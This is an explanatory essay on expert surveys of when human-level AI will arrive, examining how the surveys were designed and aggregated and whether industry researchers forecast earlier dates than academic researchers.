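# Industry and academic AI researchers' estimates of when human-level AI arrives

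## What the surveys asked and how they recorded employers

Since 2016, several teams have asked machine learning researchers when artificial intelligence will match or beat people at every kind of work. People in the field call such a forecast a timeline and usually give it as the year by which the chance reaches 50%. The respondents include both company and university researchers, and observers often say that the company researchers expect human-level AI sooner. Checking this requires splitting the answers by employer, which is difficult. It also requires comparing the questions carefully, because small changes in wording have moved the answers by decades.

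The main evidence is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. AI Impacts, a research project in Berkeley, ran it with collaborators in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2018) reports the 2016 survey, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the other two. Two other teams surveyed similar people. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reports a 2018 poll of conference attendees, and *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey of conference authors.

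### What counts as human-level AI

The series' main measure is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers." By this definition, HLMI has not arrived if people are still better or cheaper at even one task. Respondents had to ignore aspects of tasks in which being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service, and to assume that science continues without major disruption. Grace and colleagues based this wording on an older survey by Müller and Bostrom, in which a machine only had to handle most professions as well as a typical person. The newer definition is stricter, so, other things being equal, it should produce later dates.

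A smaller group of respondents answered a question about full automation of labour (FAOL) instead. FAOL is the point at which machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. In 2023 the 50% year was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL, even though the two definitions describe nearly the same event, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks.

Grace and colleagues say they do not know what accounts for this, but they point to two differences in the questionnaire. Only the HLMI respondents read the instruction about undisrupted science, and the FAOL respondents first had to estimate when four jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) would be automated, then think of a job likely to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about the hardest job to automate might well lead respondents to give a later final date, though nobody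 has shown that it does. An industry figure for one question cannot be meaningfully compared with an academic figure for the other, because the choice of question alone changes the estimate by about 70 years.

Both questions concern what machines could do, whether or not anyone deploys them. The instructions read, "Think feasibility, not adoption." The questionnaire defines "feasible" only in a different section, where respondents estimated when machines could do narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel (39 tasks in the 2023 survey). In that section, a task counts as feasible once any of the "best resourced labs" could get a machine to do it within a year if the lab chose to.

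The best-resourced labs mostly belong to companies, and Zhang and colleagues note that academic labs typically have less computing power. On the narrow tasks, a university researcher is therefore forecasting what another employer's lab could do, with staff and machines the researcher may never have seen up close, while a company researcher may be forecasting what their own colleagues could do. The HLMI question mentions no lab, though some respondents probably read it the same way. In 2016 it also came before the narrow tasks in the questionnaire, so people who saw both would generally have answered it before seeing the narrow-task definition.

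For their 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues changed both standards. They asked about "human-level" machine intelligence, which has the same initials as the earlier term but is less demanding. Machines must collectively perform more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them, but they need not be cheaper. The list of tasks comes from O*NET, a database of what occupations involve. For the narrow tasks, the team replaced "feasible" with "achieved and made public". The new wording is easier to verify, but respondents now have to guess whether a lab will want to do the task and whether it will announce the result.

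Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked when AI systems could do 50%, 90% or 99% of the tasks that people currently do for pay, at or above the level of a typical human. For the two higher thresholds, they asked once about many narrow systems taken together and once about a single broadly capable system. They avoided the term HLMI and all similar terms.

### From three answers to one curve

For HLMI, a respondent gives three pairs of a date and a probability. In the series, a random half of respondents answered in the fixed-probabilities form: in how many years will the chance of HLMI reach 10%, 50% and 90%? The other half answered in the fixed-years form: how likely is HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years? (Most of the other milestones use 50 years as the last horizon. The 40 was a mistake in the first survey, and the later waves kept it for consistency. The 2018 paper lists the horizons as 10, 25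 and 50, which the later papers contradict.)

The two forms are logically equivalent, but respondents answer them differently. Grace and colleagues report that in 2023 the fixed-probabilities group put the 50% point 17 years away, while the fixed-years group put it 34 years away. Research on forecasting gives no clear guidance on which form is more accurate, so the analysts combine them. If one sector receives a larger share of the fixed-years questionnaires by chance, it will seem to expect human-level AI later than it does.

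An invented respondent shows how the analysts get from three answers to a curve. Suppose she gives HLMI a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. The analysts want a smooth line that starts at zero, climbs towards certainty and passes as near as possible to her three points. They use the gamma distribution, a standard family of curves for waiting times, in which the probability that HLMI has arrived t years after the survey is

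F(t) = (1/Γ(k)) ∫ x^(k−1) e^(−x) dx, with x running from 0 to t/θ.

Here Γ(k) is a constant that makes the curve level off at 100%. The shape k determines how the curve bends, and the scale θ stretches it along the time axis. A computer finds the values of k and θ that minimize the sum of the squared differences between F(t) and her stated probabilities. For this respondent, k = 1.5 and θ = 17 years fit her answers very closely, giving 10%, 50% and 88% at her three dates.

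A sceptic might answer the fixed-years form with 2%, 5% and 15%. A gamma curve with the same shape and a scale of 100 years fits these answers well. It crosses 50% about 118 years out, far beyond the longest horizon in the question, so his "50% year" is an extrapolation from the curve.

The analysts combine the two people's forecasts by averaging the heights of their curves in each year. Twenty years out, her 50% and his 6% average to 28%. The averaged curve reaches 50% after roughly 43 years, whereas averaging their two 50% dates would have given 69 years. The aggregate forecast averages the curves from every usable response in the same way, and the headline year is when it crosses 50%.

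With this method, very distant forecasts keep the combined curve low for a long time. In 2023 the analysts entered "never" as 100,000,000 years, which in practice gives a curve that stays at zero. Zhang and colleagues preferred to use the median shape and median scale across respondents, partly because this reduces the effect of outliers. When they reanalyzed the 2016 answers this way, the 50% year was 2058, compared with 2061 under the original method. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also fitted gamma curves and combined them with a median technique. Differences of two or three years between surveys may result entirely from how the answers were combined.

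### The surveys side by side

NeurIPS (called NIPS until 2018) and ICML are two of the leading machine learning conferences, and most of the people in these surveys came from their author lists. IJCAI is a broader AI conference. HLAI was a joint meeting in Prague for people interested specifically in human-level AI.

| Year | Team | Who received it | Responses | Standard | 50% year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
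| 2016 | Grace and colleagues | Authors at NIPS and ICML 2015 | 352 of 1,634 (21%) | HLMI: every task, better and more cheaply | 2061 |
| 2018 | Gruetzemacher and colleagues | Attendees of ICML, IJCAI and HLAI | 164 complete, from 406 addresses (40%) | 90% or 99% of paid tasks, by narrow systems together | 2043 for 90%, 2068 for 99% |
| 2019 | Zhang and colleagues | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML 2018 | 524 of 2,652 (20%) | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks | 2060 |
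| 2022 | Grace and colleagues | Half of the authors at NeurIPS and ICML 2021, at random | 738 of about 4,271 (17%) | HLMI, as in 2016 | 2060 |
| 2023 | Grace and colleagues | Authors at six venues in 2022 | 2,778 of 18,459 (15%) | HLMI, as in 2016 | 2047 |

Fewer people contributed to each forecast than the response counts suggest. Teams gave many questions only to random subsets of respondents, and some respondents skipped questions or gave impossible answers, such as a probability that falls over time. The HLMI forecast uses answers from 461 people in 2022 and 1,714 in 2023. The 2019 forecast uses answers from 289 of the 524 respondents, mainly because 214 did not answer the forecasting questions.

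AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) puts the 50% point 36.6 years out, which it gives as 2059, while the later journal article on the same survey gives 2060. AI Impacts cautions on the same page that much of the 2019 data is not directly comparable with the series, because Zhang's team reworded so many questions. That seems right, and it makes the 2019 result a little odd. The 2019 survey asked about 90% of tasks rather than all of them, which should give an earlier date, yet its result of 2060 is almost exactly what the stricter definition produced in 2016 and 2022. Perhaps respondents do not pay close attention to the difference.

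Of the 164 people who completed the 2018 survey, 45 came from HLAI, a meeting about human-level AI. HLAI attendees are not a cross-section of the field, and they forecast earlier dates than the other respondents, so the 2018 dates also need caution.

The 13-year drop between 2022 and 2023 apparently does not reflect the four added venues (ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI and the journal JMLR). Grace and colleagues compared authors from the two original conferences with those from the added venues and found HLMI forecasts within about three months of each other.

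Their article appeared in October 2025 and covers no wave after 2023. It is unclear whether AI Impacts ran another in 2024 or later. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports newer forecasts from April and May 2026, but it is not part of this series, and its panel mixes AI scientists with industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and skilled forecasters.

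### Who counts as industry

The teams that looked up employers did so largely to check whether respondents resembled non-respondents. None of these surveys seems to have been meant mainly to compare sectors.

For their 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues took background information on respondents from public sources such as academic websites, LinkedIn and Google Scholar. They counted 82% of respondents in academia and 21% in industry. The figures total 103%, so at least 3% of respondents were counted in both groups, and more if some were in neither. The team collected citation counts and seniority in February 2017, about eight months after the survey closed. If they looked up employers at the same time, a few people will have changed jobs in between.

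The overlap is much larger in 2019. Zhang and colleagues also worked from public information, and they placed 80% of respondents in academia and 35% in industry. At least 15% were therefore in both, which is at least two-fifths of those in industry. Any comparison of "industry" with "academia" that uses both labels as they stand counts these people in both groups. The team's statistical model has a single yes-or-no entry for an academic workplace, so it puts each person who works in both into only one group.

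For the 2022 and 2023 surveys, Grace and colleagues describe a lookup that covered only samples of 369 respondents and 589 nonrespondents. They call the entries their "best guesses from available public data". Only about three in five respondents in 2023 received the HLMI question and gave a usable answer, so a comparison of sectors using only this lookup would have about 230 forecasts, far fewer than the full 1,714.

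The first published employment categories clearly based on respondents' own reports came in 2018, when Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked for employer and job title and sorted the answers into six roles: graduate student, academic, researcher, engineer, executive and founder. Self-reports have the advantage of being current and showing which job a person regards as the main one. But these roles do not always match sectors. A "researcher" could work in a corporate lab or a public institute, and a graduate student might be spending the year at a company.

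Several common kinds of career fall between the groups whichever method a team uses:

- Professors with joint appointments spend part of the week at a company. A university web page will suggest academia and a LinkedIn profile may suggest industry, so the label depends on which one the coder opens first.
- PhD students take internships at companies. Students made up 33% of the 2019 respondents, so a rule for interns could shift a fair number of people.
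- Staff of corporate research labs publish at the same conferences as professors, and often with them. Pluribus, the poker program that beat top professionals in 2019, came from Facebook and Carnegie Mellon University together.
- Founders and employees of start-ups may have left a university only months earlier and may still hold a post there.

The label "industry" is also broad, covering both frontier labs (companies that train the most capable models) and firms that apply modest models to advertising or insurance. The published categories do not separate the two, although the popular claim about early timelines is usually about people at frontier labs.

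Four of the five surveys drew their invitations from lists of published authors. For the latest wave, described in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the team collected names from papers published in 2022 and found email addresses for 92% of them. This method excludes engineers who run large training jobs but aren't named on conference papers, and scientists whose employers keep their work private. The 2018 survey could have reached such people if they went to Stockholm or Prague that summer. In the other four, "industry" means company researchers who publish, probably the part of the industry most like a university.

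## Three views of the gap and what each predicts

People disagree about whether company researchers expect human-level AI sooner than university researchers do, and if so, why. According to the information view, company researchers expect it sooner because they have seen things that university researchers have not. According to the selection and incentives view, they were already inclined to expect fast progress when they joined, and now have careers, and often company shares, that depend on it. According to the no-gap view, working researchers in both sectors hold much the same opinions, and a few executives create a misleading impression of a gap.

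Much of the argument predates the current AI boom. In *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, Grace (2015) asked why people working on artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI with the full range of human mental abilities) gave earlier dates than other AI researchers. They may have been over-optimistic about their own projects, they may have known more, or optimists may have been more likely to enter the subfield. Grace compared subfields, not employers, but the same reasoning applies easily to industry and academia.

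### What company researchers can see

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had recently left OpenAI, stated the information view most boldly. Aschenbrenner (2024) wrote that "a few hundred people", most of them in San Francisco and the AI labs, understood what was about to happen, and that almost everyone else would find out later. In this view, industry and academic researchers disagree because they see the evidence at different times. Grace had already suggested that some researchers may be "close enough to the action" to see what others will learn only gradually.

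The most obvious thing industry researchers see early is the next model, because companies always train and use a model before they sell it. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at the two companies, who said both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Some of these models' abilities are already public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproved for more than 150 years. But a university researcher who reads the proof still doesn't know how much help the model needed, or what else it tried and failed to do.

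The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who works for neither company, expects this head start to grow. *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Patel, 2026) argues that as progress speeds up, the same number of months between internal use and public release will mean a larger difference in ability between internal and public models. The delay may also get longer, because preparing a model for the public takes safeguards, legal work and extra training, all of which slow a company's own research, and a company racing to build superintelligence has less and less reason to do that work.

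Company researchers also see how well scaling is working. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was among the first to document scaling laws, the regular improvement in AI systems as developers add computing power and training tasks. He argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* that if this improvement continues, AI will be better than people at essentially everything within a few years. The scaling laws are published, but only the company knows whether its latest and largest training run kept to the trend, and few universities could afford to check. AI100's *What should the roles of academia and industry be*, part of a long-running Stanford study of AI, put private American spending on AI at over $80 billion, compared with an estimated $1.5 billion in federal research money outside defence in 2020.

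Amodei's argument also relies on his own experience, which is harder to pass on. After watching five years of progress from inside Anthropic and seeing the models due in the next few months, he writes, "I can feel the pace of progress, and the clock ticking down." In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, from September 2026, he reported a further sharp acceleration since about the summer.

The newest inside evidence is AI's effect on the researchers' own work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks measure what models can do, but that showing how much they speed up AI development takes "direct evidence from within AI companies". As of May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.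 When Anthropic polled 130 research staff that March, their median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with AI as they would without it. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that "if anything, the speed will accelerate further."

This is a strong case, but it assumes that people near the evidence also read it correctly. People are not very good at judging how much a tool speeds them up. In another survey of Anthropic staff, the average answer was also about fourfold. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group outside the labs, uses that survey as an input but puts the present speed-up in coding at only about twofold. It also considers a study by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, which found a speed-up of between 1.04 and 1.2 times. METR thinks its figures are too low, because people who found AI useful were less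 willing to take part. The true figure is therefore uncertain even to those who have the inside data.

The AI Futures Project's use of the survey also shows that inside information reaches outsiders. Anthropic published its productivity figures within months of collecting them, so a university researcher who read them in June knew much of what Anthropic's staff had known in the spring, though without their firsthand experience.

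### Believers join, and belief pays

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a research programme on the future of AI at Cambridge, offers a simpler explanation in *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025). He says people who are "very optimistic about how powerful the present techniques are" are probably more likely to take a job at a company that is betting on those techniques. This could produce a gap even if nobody is dishonest or biased.

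AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* describes how this would work. A person's timeline depends partly on their knowledge of AI and partly on other things, such as general optimism or how they interpret the history of technology. If optimists are more likely to enter a group, the group's average timeline will be earlier than its knowledge alone would justify.

To see how large the effect could be, imagine 100 equally well-informed graduates whose forecasts for human-level AI are spread evenly between 10 and 60 years away. If the 50 with the earliest forecasts join companies and the other 50 stay in universities, the company average is 22.5 years and the university average is 47.5. That is a gap of 25 years, even though nobody's forecast has changed because of their work. Real sorting is surely much weaker. Suppose instead that companies hire 30 of the 50 graduates with earlier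 forecasts and 20 of the 50 with later ones. The averages are then 32.5 and 37.5 years, a gap of 5 years.

Amodei's own career fits the pattern to some extent. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he says that he left biology for AI in 2014 because the progress he had seen convinced him that AI would eventually be the best way to speed up medical research. He therefore held this belief before he joined the field. But he based it on evidence, so a group of people like him would be selected for their belief and perhaps also right.

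Hiring could strengthen the sorting. A company founded to build extremely powerful AI will presumably prefer applicants who think it can be done, and applicants who think otherwise may never apply or may drop out of a long interview process. This is an inference from the companies' purpose, and evidence of how they choose between candidates would be better.

People who work at AI companies may also gain from the belief that human-level AI is near. Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, told Barfield that companies have made big investments "and they have to pay off". Nolan (2026) reported in June that Anthropic, which has since gone public, had a valuation of almost $1 trillion. An employee with shares does better if investors think that human-level AI is near. Quartz made the same point about Amodei, describing one of his warnings as coming "from a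 podium built out of venture capital". Aschenbrenner has a stake as well. Three months after his essay, he founded Situational Awareness, an investment firm that expects AI to be the main driver of market returns over the next decade.

Feeling that their work matters may be a more important reward for people than money. Someone who works long hours on a project, and perhaps moved across the world for it, will want it to matter, and it matters more if it is close to succeeding. Grace also mentions the planning fallacy, the common tendency to underestimate how long one's own work will take. For someone building human-level AI, that error alone will make their timeline too short.

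Company researchers say many things that are bad for business, which is a problem for the view that financial interest shapes their opinions. According to Mills, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI think the strongest internal models cannot be safely released, and some insiders want the companies to stop training new ones. Amodei wants to slow down.

Kersting replies that companies also use fear as a sales pitch. He caricatures their message as "this is so dangerous that only I can operate it". That seems a fair suspicion about executives. It is less convincing about staff who anonymously tell a reporter they fear their executives will put profit before safety, since that makes their employer look bad. However, these employees could be sincerely afraid and still have picked up their timelines from a workplace where everybody shares them.

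#### The same charge against academics

University researchers have interests too. If scaling up existing methods is enough to produce human-level AI, the most important work in their field is happening where they can't do it. Their years spent on other approaches lose some of their value, and so do grant proposals arguing that current methods will fail. It is therefore convenient for researchers who can't afford to scale to believe that scaling will soon stall. AI100 describes a language-processing project in which researchers trained nearly 4,800 models, at an estimated cost of $103,000 to $350,000 in cloud computing, and calls such investments impossible for most academics. That was in 2021, when models were far smaller.

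Selection also affects universities, because each believer who leaves makes the remaining faculty slightly more sceptical on average. AI100 cites a count of 131 AI faculty who left for industry between 2004 and 2018, and another 90 who cut back their academic roles to work there. In the invented example above, the university group's estimate is too late by exactly as much as the company group's is too early.

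This charge has no advocate as quotable as Kersting, though AI Impacts comes closest. It says that part of the difference between optimistic specialists and everyone else should come from everyone else being too pessimistic. It adds that most of the error should lie with the specialists, because they are the smaller group and therefore less typical. Whether that holds for company researchers depends on how many there are, and the companies have been growing.

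Professors can also benefit from early timelines, because excitement about AI brings universities students and new departments. Kersting thinks computers will take a long time to match human intelligence, if they ever do, because of its diversity and quality. Amodei thinks they will match it soon because a decade-long trend has not yet broken. Each has something to gain from being believed, which is a reason to check their arguments more carefully but doesn't help decide who is correct.

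### The case that there is hardly any gap

Both explanations assume that the gap is real. One reason to doubt this is that the sectors are closely connected. AI100 concluded in 2021 that the once fairly clear division between academic and industrial AI research had eroded. Company researchers contributed 21% of the papers at the 2020 NeurIPS conference. Interns, founders and part-time professors are hard to classify by sector because they belong to both. People who trained in the same departments, read the same papers and sometimes share an office should not have estimates that differ by decades.

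If industry researchers don't expect human-level AI sooner than academics do, the popular impression that they do must have another source. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* attributes the early predictions to the AI leaders "with the loudest microphones", among them Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk. A handful of chief executives are not a sample of industry researchers, and several of them are not researchers.

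Early predictions also get more attention, whoever makes them. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* describes ten hypothetical writers who each write a book about the year 2050 and who expect human-level AI in ten different decades of the century. Only those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, because the others don't think it will happen in the period they are describing, so a reader who collects predictions from the books will find only early ones. Similarly, an executive who thinks AGI is three years away is probably more likely to give a speech about it than one who thinks it is fifty years away, who will talk about this year's products instead.

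Some prominent sceptics work in industry. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the news agency AFP in 2025 that "just scaling up LLMs" (the large language models behind chatbots) would not produce human-level AI, as Barfield reports. LeCun was also a professor at New York University, so he could be counted in either sector. Gizmodo also cites Marc Benioff of the software company Salesforce, who called the hype around AGI "hypnosis", and Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, who called the pursuit of superintelligence "absurd", though his remark may be an objection to the goal more than a forecast. By contrast, Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known academics in the field, warns about the dangers of powerful AI.

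AI100 and Gizmodo supply premises for the conclusion that the sectors agree about timelines, but neither argues for it, and AI100's description of mixing is five years old. The premises also hold better for the company researchers who publish, and whom the surveys mostly reached, than for engineers who work with unreleased models all day and publish nothing. The no-gap view is therefore least plausible for the few hundred people Aschenbrenner had in mind.

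### Predictions

The table lists what we would expect to find if each view fully explained the gap. No proponent of any view has stated all five predictions, so most of them are derived from the arguments above.

| | Information view | Selection and incentives view | No-gap view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign across surveys | Industry earlier, most clearly in recent surveys, as companies hold back stronger models | Industry earlier in old and new surveys alike | Sometimes industry earlier, sometimes academia |
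| Size | Usually months to a few years; larger when progress surprises insiders | From slight to a couple of decades, depending on how strongly people sort | Near zero among researchers of similar age, education and subfield |
| Differences within industry | Earliest dates from people who use unreleased models, whatever their pay | Earliest dates from founders, shareholders and people who joined for the mission | As much disagreement within companies as between sectors; some executives stand apart |
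| Forecast accuracy | Company researchers more accurate, especially about the next year or two | Company researchers too early, university researchers somewhat too late | No difference by sector |
| Change of job | Dates move after joining, as the person sees internal work | Selection: dates are early before joining and stay put. Incentives: dates move after joining, and move back once the stake is gone | Little or no change |

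The sizes need some explanation, because secret models sound as though they should produce an enormous gap. Let M(t) be the year that company researchers name for a 50% chance when someone asks them at time t. Suppose university researchers reason in the same way but see everything with a delay of L. They will name the year that company researchers were naming L ago, so

gap = M(t − L) − M(t).

Inside information separates the two sectors' estimates only when it surprises the insiders. Suppose the delay is six months. If company researchers have brought their date forward by two years in that time, the gap is two years. But employees who watch an unreleased model do exactly what everyone expected have learned something without gaining a reason to change their date, so there is no gap, however powerful the model is.

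Disagreement about how much AI already speeds up research would produce gaps of similar size. In a simple model from the AI Futures Project, the speed-up in coding, minus one, grows exponentially until AI can automate coding, so the starting value determines how many doublings remain. An insider who believes in a fourfold speed-up starts from 3 and an outsider who believes in a twofold one starts from 1, which puts the insider ahead by log₂(3/1), or about 1.6 doublings. If a doubling takes six months (a figure chosen only for illustration), their dates differ by less than ten months. If the outsider believes in a speed-up of only 1.2 times, the difference is log₂(3/0.2), or about 3.9 doublings, which take about two years. A gap of ten or twenty years would require a more basic disagreement.

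Selection has no such limit. In a collection of public predictions, AI Impacts found a gap of about two decades between AGI researchers and other AI researchers, and took this as roughly the most that selection could explain there. Selection into companies or universities is probably weaker than selection into a small subfield full of enthusiasts, so two decades seems a generous upper limit for its effect on the gap between industry and academia.

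Averaging over a whole sector can also obscure a real difference. Suppose one in ten industry respondents works at a frontier lab and names a date ten years earlier than everyone else, while the other nine agree with the professors. The average industry date is then only one year earlier than the academic one. The information view could therefore be right about frontier labs even if a survey of thousands of authors found almost no gap between industry and academia.

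Accuracy alone does not clearly distinguish better information from optimism. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that company leaders came closer than other groups, as the information view predicts. But when AI progresses faster than most people expected, anyone who habitually names early dates will score well, including people who were selected for optimism and have no inside knowledge. Inside knowledge should also help a forecaster judge tasks separately. Someone who has used the next model should know which tasks it has nearly mastered and which it still fails at, and should give late dates for the tasks it fails at. An optimist without that knowledge will give dates for those tasks that are too early.

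A change of job is the most informative of the five, provided that someone recorded the person's forecasts before and after. According to *Situational Awareness* (2024), a set of slides from Rose-Hulman, an American engineering college, Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which aimed to ensure that AI systems much smarter than humans follow human intent, until the company fired him in April 2024. His essay came out in June and his investment firm followed in September. Without an earlier forecast to compare, his case doesn't show whether he held these expectations before he joined, formed them from what he saw at OpenAI, or absorbed them from his colleagues.

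### Where the views part

If industry researchers gave earlier dates in every survey, that would count against the no-gap view but would not help decide between the other two. Early dates at frontier labs would not help either, since those labs have the most secrets, the keenest believers and the most valuable shares. Grace considered whether the spread of people's dates could help. Over-optimism about one's own project might cut every waiting time by the same fraction, selection would fill the group with people from the early end of the general range, and expertise might produce a narrower band of dates. But the resulting graphs would look too similar to tell apart, at least with the data available in 2015.

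The effects of information and incentives can be separated by looking at people who have only one of the two. Outside specialists sometimes test a model before its release and own no shares in the company, while investors own shares but may never see an unreleased model. If access to unreleased models explains the gap, the testers' timelines should resemble those of lab staff. If financial incentives explain it, the investors' timelines should. People who leave a lab and sell their shares also provide a useful comparison, because they lose their financial stake at once but their knowledge goes out of date over months.

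Selection is easiest to detect before people start work. If selection explains the gap, students who are about to join a company should already expect human-level AI earlier than equally able classmates who are about to stay in a university. AI Impacts also points out that this kind of bias matters only where people forecast by personal judgement rather than by an explicit procedure that others can check. If both groups had to extrapolate the same public trend by the same method, a gap caused by optimism should mostly close. A gap caused by private data would also close at first, but it would reopen as soon as the company researchers could use their own data.

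All of these causes can affect the same person. Someone like Amodei finds the evidence for fast progress persuasive, joins the field because of it, sees more evidence that others don't have, and ends up owning part of a very valuable company. The disagreement is then about how much each cause contributes. As Grace notes, if the early dates reflect expertise, people should give them more weight, and if they reflect selection or the planning fallacy, people should correct for that first. If there is no gap, people can ignore who employs a researcher.

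The information view and the no-gap view conflict less with each other than either does with the selection and incentives view. The information view is mainly about a few hundred people with access to the best models, while the no-gap view is mainly about the thousands who publish, so both could be true. If selection is strong, estimates from published researchers in industry and academia should differ too, because those researchers also chose where to work.

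## Whether the gap points the same way in every survey

Only the 2019 survey has a published estimate of the difference between industry and academic timelines. University researchers gave somewhat later dates than company researchers that year, but the estimate is so uncertain that the true difference could easily run the other way. The teams behind the other surveys of machine learning authors published either no comparison by employer or a general remark without a number. This evidence is therefore not enough to show that the gap points the same way in every survey.

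### The estimate from 2019

Zhang and colleagues used regressions to examine which traits go with early or late dates for human-level AI. The outcome was the logarithm of the number of years until a respondent's curve reached 50%, calculated for 289 respondents. Each coefficient estimates how much the outcome differs between people who differ in one trait but are alike in the others. Because the outcome is a logarithm, a coefficient of b means that the wait for human-level AI is e^b times as long.

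Two of their three models include a variable for working in academia. One uses only facts about a person's work: citations, conference, familiarity with AI safety and type of workplace. The other adds gender, years since the undergraduate degree, region of education, the form of the question, and how good or bad the person expected human-level AI to be for humanity. The first two columns of figures below are the published results, and the last two are calculated from them.

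| Model | Coefficient for academia | Standard error | Academics' wait compared with others' | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work traits only | 0.087 | 0.174 | 9% longer | 22% shorter to 53% longer |
| All traits | 0.176 | 0.177 | 19% longer | 16% shorter to 69% longer |

If company researchers put the 50% point 40 years away, these estimates of 9% and 19% would place the academic date about four or eight years later. Both differences are in the direction of the popular claim. But if the sectors did not differ at all, chance alone would produce a coefficient at least as far from zero as the smaller one in about 60% of samples, and at least as far as the larger one in about a third. The increase from 9% to 19% between the models is also too small to interpret, at only half a standard error.

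People who work in both sectors have only a small effect on this comparison. Zhang's team plotted separate curves for 223 people in academia and 87 in "industry and other", but did not give a 50% year for either group. The groups add up to 310 people, but there were only 289 forecasters, so at least 21 people appear in both curves. If the regression counts anyone with a university post as an academic, it compares 223 people with about 66. The 21 who also work elsewhere are roughly a tenth of the academic group. Even if they all think like their company colleagues, they would shrink the measured gap by only about a tenth, which is too little to make a large gap look small.

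Other factors predicted the dates more strongly than employer did in the same models. People with undergraduate degrees from Asia gave earlier dates than those with North American degrees, and people who answered the fixed-probabilities question gave earlier dates than those who answered the fixed-years one. The paper puts these differences at 49% and 57%, apparently by reading the coefficients directly as percentages. The correct conversion gives a little under 40% and about 43%. Zhang and colleagues ask anyone citing the significant results to add that none would survive a correction for testing many factors at once. If even the strongest predictors are this uncertain, we can learn very little from a weak one such as employer.

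### The people asked twice

The same team wrote again to all 352 respondents from 2016, and 84 replied. To the team's knowledge, nobody had recontacted a group of AI forecasters before. For 49 of those who replied, the team could compare individual HLMI forecasts from 2016 and 2019 that both used the original definition. The year in which these 49 people's combined forecast reached a 50% chance of HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076.

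The team found no significant difference between the combined curves, despite the apparently considerable change of mind. The results also differed between the two forms of the question. Among the 27 people who named years for fixed probabilities, the median wait for a 50% chance fell from 47 years to 40, making the date slightly earlier, about 2059 instead of 2063. Among the 22 who gave probabilities for fixed years, the median chance of HLMI within 40 years fell from 22% to 10%. Tested separately, only the second group's change was significant (p = 0.03, against 0.86 for the first).

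Zhang and colleagues describe the panel by gender, citations, start of PhD and place of undergraduate study, but not by employer, and they report its forecasts only for everyone together. Splitting the forecasts by employer could have tested how people's dates change when they switch sector, but only on a very small scale. If a fifth of the 49 panel members worked in industry, as in the full 2016 survey, the industry group had about ten people, or five for each form of the question. Presumably even fewer had changed sector in three years.

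AI Impacts has a longer panel. For its 2022 survey, it contacted everyone who had completed the 2016 or 2019 surveys and asked them the same questions they had received before, to compare their answers over time. The 2022 results page does not include the panel's answers. Combined with each person's employer at each date, those answers would probably be the best available evidence on whether joining a company changes a researcher's forecast.

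### Surveys with no sector comparison

The 2016 survey team knew, at least roughly, where its respondents worked, and reported the shares in academia and industry. But when Grace and colleagues looked for traits that predicted HLMI dates, their regression included gender, citations, seniority, question form and region of undergraduate study, but not employer. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives more detail than the paper, including median answers for HLMI, several occupations and each narrow task, but doesn't split any of them by sector.

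The small number of industry respondents can't fully explain why the paper has no separate HLMI curve for them. About 259 people received the HLMI question in 2016. If 21% of them worked in industry, as in the full sample, there were about 54 industry forecasts. The paper includes separate HLMI curves for 53 people who had studied in the United States, 36 from China, 20 from India and 16 from France. A curve for industry would have been no less reliable than these.

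The 2016 paper doesn't compare industry and academic researchers, which is weak evidence against an enormous gap that year and no evidence about the gap's direction. The paper has a section on regional differences, where the combined estimate was 30 years for people who had studied in Asia and 74 years for those who had studied in North America. If company researchers had expected human-level AI decades sooner than professors did, the team might have noticed and reported that too. But nothing in the paper indicates that they checked.

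The regional results from 2016 also show why one figure per survey may not be enough. In the regression, people educated in Europe expected HLMI sooner than people educated in North America. Europeans also gave the earlier date for full automation of labour, by about 38 years. Yet they gave *later* dates for two of the four specific occupations:

| Median years until machines could do the job | Europe | North America |
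|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 13.2 | 10.6 |
| Retail salesperson | 18.8 | 20.2 |
| Surgeon | 46.4 | 41.0 |
| AI researcher | 80.0 | 123.6 |
| All occupations | 130.8 | 168.6 |

Some of these differences are small and may be noise, but the same could happen between industry and academia. Company researchers might expect AI to automate their own work earlier than professors expect, but be more cautious about robots, perhaps because they have seen robotics projects fail. A survey could then show industry giving earlier or later dates than academia, depending on which question an analyst reported.

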